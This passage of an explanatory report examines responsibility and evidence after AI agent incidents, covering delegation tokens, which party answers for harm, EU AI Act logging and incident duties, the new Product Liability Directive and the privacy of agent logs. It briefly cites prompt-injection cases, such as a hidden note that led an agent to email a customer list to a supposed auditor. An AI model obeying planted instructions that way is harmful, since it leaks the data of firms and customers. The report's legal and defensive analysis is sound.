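A service should base its access decision on the subject, the current actor and the limits. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are listed only for information, so the service must not grant access because of them. They still help an investigator, who could otherwise mistake document-agent's decision for Ana's.

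An OAuth token does not always mean that a person made a decision, because a program can also get one on its own behalf. Zhao therefore does not count such tokens as approval in the email policy described earlier, but one person's approval may cover several documents for the same recipient. Under the IETF draft on agent authorisation, a confirmation in the agent's own chat window does not itself give permission.

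In the hidden-note case, a token limited to Ben's address would have stopped the agent from emailing the customer list to the supposed auditor. Limiting tokens this way would have helped less at Binance, because someone who controls an engineer's computer can often obtain genuine tokens in that engineer's name. Requiring approval on a separate device makes this harder, provided the device shows exactly what the person is approving.

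Even a perfect token cannot show what the approver understood. Zhao says the records cannot settle that question or legal responsibility, and leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

### Who should answer for the harm

The attacker is the most obvious person to blame but is often unknown or out of reach. That leaves the parties who made, distributed or used the component, and each can reasonably argue that another is responsible.

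| Party | Best case for holding it responsible | Best case against |
|---|---|---|
| Extension author | The author chose the code and its dependencies, and can correct them for everyone | The author may be an unpaid volunteer whose account someone hijacked |
| Marketplace | It can examine every upload, remove bad components and warn the people who installed them | It cannot review a linked page that changes later, and heavy liability could drive out small authors |
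| Deploying firm | It selected the component, set the agent's permissions and usually holds the logs | It cannot inspect a remote server or retrain the model |
| Model provider | It is best placed to make the model resist planted instructions | It does not control the firm's permissions, and malicious code can act without the model |
| User | The user made the request and may have approved the harmful action | The user rarely sees the hidden text or code behind an approval screen |

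The deploying firm seems the right party to answer first to an outsider who is harmed. It decides whether an agent that summarises documents can also send customer data to any address, and it is the only party that has a contract or direct relationship with most of the others. If it pays compensation, it can then try to recover the money from an author or provider whose mistake caused the harm. Answering first would be harsh on a firm that took every reasonable precaution, so the records should also count in its favour.

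Lee (이, 2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a South Korean lawyer's column on the Binance theft, reaches a similar position under that country's data protection law. A firm that uses another company's AI keeps its duty to protect personal data and must supervise any company that processes the data for it. Its liability for a hack is not automatic and would depend on whether its safeguards matched the risk and whether excessive permissions made the damage worse. Lee recommends that contracts with AI suppliers specify when they must report an incident, which records they must hand over and how the parties will share the cost. Such a contract cannot remove the firm's own legal duties.

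The case for blaming the user is usually the weakest. Someone who knowingly tells an agent to steal is responsible for the theft, but someone who clicks "approve" on the fortieth routine request is less clearly responsible for what follows. The EU's AI Act recognises part of this problem by requiring that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

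### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rules on logs cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. An agent that summarises contracts and sends emails usually belongs to neither group, so these rules would not require its operator to keep a log.

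For systems that are high-risk, the Act sets these duties:

| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | A report within 15 days of learning of the incident, with shorter limits for some cases |

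Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. The incident duty covers the same systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates.

Article 12 describes what the logs should help people do, such as spot risks and monitor the system. For most systems it does not list the fields to record, and Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A provider might comply with a log that leaves out the exact version of a skill. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is more concrete. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied deletes runtime logs after 24 hours, so a firm using it in a high-risk system would have to save them elsewhere.

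Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report a death within ten days and the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The duty to report begins once the provider finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This should help preserve evidence, although emergency responders will often want to change the system immediately.

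Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outsiders still lack a standard way to get evidence from a model provider. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers on sharing the necessary information, but it exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components, which would include many public skills.

Two technical standards may supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems. By 2025 it had reached the draft international standard stage, at which national bodies comment and vote. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A company can use it to obtain a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only after the standard is finished and the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

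### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act does not set out when a victim is entitled to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers some compensation claims. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. A manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. If an attacker exploits a security defect in the manufacturer's agent, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the victim.

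The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its author supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the same software into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software. It is less clear whether the directive covers skills. A skill's scripts look like software, but under the directive's recitals information is not a product, and a SKILL.md file may contain only written instructions. Courts will have to decide whether text that directs an agent is more like a program or a manual.

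A marketplace can be liable in limited circumstances, such as when it presents another trader's product as its own and cannot promptly identify a responsible supplier in the EU. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them without working out how much each component contributed. The companies can then argue among themselves about their shares.

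The rules on evidence could matter more than any of this. A victim who has shown that a claim is plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also make certain presumptions, which the company can try to rebut:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The company failed to disclose the required evidence, the product broke a relevant safety rule, or it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use |
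| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect |
| Either or both | The victim faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, and has shown that the defect or causal link is likely |

These presumptions give companies a good reason to keep useful logs. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs and its maker cannot produce the evidence a court orders it to disclose, the maker may have to prove that the product was not defective.

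But the directive protects only individuals, and only against certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves. The company whose customer list went to an attacker would have to rely on a contract or another law, and so would Binance. Customers on the list might have a claim under data protection law.

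In the US, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a federal court to tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them to keep them from the other side. If the party was merely careless, the court can order no more than is needed to repair the other side's disadvantage. The rule also applies only to records that the party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. The EU directive does not require proof of such intent before a court presumes a defect, so an operator with poor logs may face a greater risk in Europe.

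### What detailed logs reveal about users

The arguments that expose a theft also contain people's messages, medical questions and financial details. In the Binance case, if engineer B had asked an agent to help with the interview assignment, a full log could have preserved the malicious code, but it could also have shown an employer that B was looking for another job.

EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act's minimum retention period applies unless data protection law requires something different. Lee advises firms to record what an agent read and did and who approved important actions, but also to limit what the records contain, how long to keep them and who can access them.

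A complete archive of an agent's context is a security risk as well as a privacy risk. It may contain more secrets than any single system the agent uses, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. Keeping only hashes would reduce that risk, but investigators would then lose the main evidence in cases like Microsoft's invoice theft.

A reasonable compromise would keep different parts of the record for different periods:

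| Part of the record | Who can normally read it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Times, component hashes, grant numbers and decisions | Security staff | A year or more |
| Full arguments, results and context, in encrypted form | Nobody, until two authorised people open it after an incident | Several months |
| The link between a grant number and a named person | The team that manages identities | As long as the first part |

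These periods are only examples. Once the firm learns of an incident, it should suspend deletion for the affected sessions and keep deleting the rest on schedule. The firm can later remove a person's content by destroying the key that encrypts it. It should also log each time someone opens the encrypted part, so that employees can see who has read their requests.

Because some attacks are delayed, the firm should make one exception to this schedule and keep the source text for each of the agent's saved memories as long as the memory exists. This intrudes less on users' privacy than keeping every conversation.
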